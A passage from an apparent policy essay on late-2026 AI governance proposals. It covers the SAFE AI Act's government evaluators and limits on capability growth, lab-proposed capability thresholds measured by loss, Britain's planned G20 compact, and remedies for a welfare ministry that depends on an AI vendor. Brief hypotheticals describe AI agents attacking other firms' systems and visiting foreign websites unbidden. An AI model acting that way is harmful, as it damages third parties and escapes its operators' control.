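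It also matters who appoints the inspector. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In both cases the company would choose its inspectors, and an inspector who hopes for another contract has a reason not to press the company too hard.

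### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. Two Democrats and one Republican in Congress published an outline on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on 2 December. The proposal is not yet law, and Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said when the outline came out that they were still seeking comments on the text.

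Hashim and colleagues call this bill the strongest of three serious ones before Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

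Most of the bill concerns states and firms. It would give the state authoritative power to forbid, and epistemic power because officials would no longer have to wait for a company to disclose what its models had done. It would also help outsiders by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If someone else's agents attacked a start-up's systems, the start-up would have a claim against the agents' developer.

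Covering internal use is an important strength. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If a licence covers only release, a company that is refused one can still use the model for its own research while no one else can use it, so the safety rule would create the exclusive access that Cotra fears.

Limits on growth could also stop a lead of a few months from becoming a decisive one. But this requires either an agreed measure of capability or a limit on inputs that companies can't easily evade. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of computing power such a limit should cover. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

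The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does towards the limit. Westover and Sheffield reject it because companies would then be unable to spend more on safety, and because serving outside customers spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. A crude limit might lead a company to cut off its customers and keep the computing power for itself.

The bill's most worrying side effect is that it strengthens the executive. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, and an official who can stop a company's most valuable product can also hint at doing so over an unrelated disagreement. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. The sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency authority as targeted in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*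 (2026). Their bill would also leave states free to adopt stronger rules. A lawyer judging the protection against misuse would check whether the final text requires written reasons, provides a quick route to a court, and sets a date on which each emergency order lapses.

Timing may be just as serious a problem. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the government would have its bluntest power without most of the testing that should guide its use.

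### Limits that companies agree among themselves

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. The proposal doesn't depend on Congress. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way to say that there are no limits.

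That is too dismissive, because a threshold can bind a company if someone else judges its safeguards. But Downes has a point about the current proposal, which sets no numerical threshold and doesn't say who would judge the safeguards. Until it does both, it is no more enforceable than the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Suppose a model gives three words in a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each just before the word appears. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means that on average it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about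 1.39. Better models score lower on both measures, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a company that reached the limit would have a reason to shift its effort to reinforcement learning.

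This objection seems to rule out using perplexity alone. The ministry's quota has the same fault, because caseworkers who must clear forty claims by evening can do so by reading less of each file. But the exchange had some value even if nobody adopts the measure, because outsiders now have figures from two competitors that they didn't have in October.

An agreement of this kind concerns relations between firms, which a map of four actors leaves out. It would probably help companies close behind the leader, since they could catch up while the leader waited at the threshold. That would reduce the danger of one company pulling far ahead, without anyone having to make the companies equal on purpose. The agreement could hurt newcomers, who would have to pay for the same demonstration of safety with far less revenue. Companies that agree on how fast to improve their products also look rather like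 a cartel. In its own statement, OpenAI credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so a competition authority should probably examine the terms before the companies sign them.

### Britain's planned compact

The third current proposal is a promise among governments, which the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate the compact, so nobody can say what it would require them to do.

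The compact would mostly affect relations among states. A government that hesitates to restrict its own companies for fear that a rival will gain an advantage could do so more easily if the rival had promised to do the same. Disclosure of incidents might help most, because a country may otherwise never learn that another country's AI agents have made unwanted visits to its websites. If the text contains only principles, though, it will have little more than narrative power.

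The compact could even delay stronger rules. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If the bill had to wait, British AI companies would gain time, whatever the compact's final terms.

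The aim that humans must remain in control has a deeper problem. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and a ruler who used obedient AI to do without soldiers, officials and voters would satisfy that aim, as would a chief executive. A compact meant to prevent concentrated power would have to specify which humans keep control and who can remove them.

### Four remedies for the ministry

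The welfare ministry can choose remedies more easily because it knows which checks have failed. The ministry can't credibly threaten to leave the company, and claimants can rarely get a wrong refusal reversed. Claimants already have a right of appeal, so the fourth remedy below strengthens that right.

| Remedy | Who gains | What could go wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trained caseworkers | The ministry and the caseworkers | Too few remain to matter in a crisis | Switch the system off for a day |
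| Buy from two suppliers | The ministry | Both resell the same developer's model | Move all claims to one supplier for a week |
| Own the system | The ministry, and the minister in particular | The ministry still needs the company's engineers | Have ministry staff repair a planted fault |
| Strengthen appeals | Claimants and the tribunal | A longer queue | See whether the model stops repeating refusals that the tribunal has overturned |

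Suppose the ministry receives 100,000 claims a year and a caseworker can decide 500 a year by hand. The ministry would need 200 caseworkers to do without the system, but only 20 to decide a tenth of the claims by hand. If the company cut off the service, those 20 would leave a backlog of about 90,000 claims a year, so a threat to cut it off would still be serious. But they could train others, and the ministry could compare their decisions with the model's.

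A second supplier weakens the threat at once, if it is independent. The ministry can also give the same 500 claims to both systems and send the disagreements to a caseworker, which would expose some errors that neither supplier had mentioned. But claimants might fairly complain if their result depended on which system happened to process the form.

Ownership would give the ministry the whole value of the benefit system, according to the Shapley values worked out earlier, provided the ministry could run the software by itself. But it does nothing for claimants, and it removes an outsider who might have refused an improper request from the minister or told a newspaper about it. A ministry that owns its system should therefore send a record of every settings change to a body that the minister doesn't control.

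Only stronger appeals give claimants more power directly. The tribunal could require reasons that a claimant can answer, and have someone who hasn't seen the model's recommendation decide the case afresh. The most useful change would be to make the ministry re-examine every refusal made on the same ground as one the tribunal has overturned. A successful appeal would then help people who never appealed, and keeping a faulty rule would create more work for the ministry.

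Ownership alone is an incomplete remedy, though an analyst who worries mainly about the company may recommend nothing else. When the analyst fills in the map again with ownership in place, the company's entries shrink and the ministry's grow, but the entry for what claimants can do stays as empty as before. Asking a claimant to read the new map helps, since people tend to notice when their own row hasn't changed.

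The ministry could reasonably start with the caseworkers and the appeals. Both cost money every year, and neither requires the company's consent. The ministry can look for a second supplier when the contract comes up for renewal, and consider ownership once it has staff who understand the system. Training new caseworkers can't wait that long, because the last people able to train them retire in four years.
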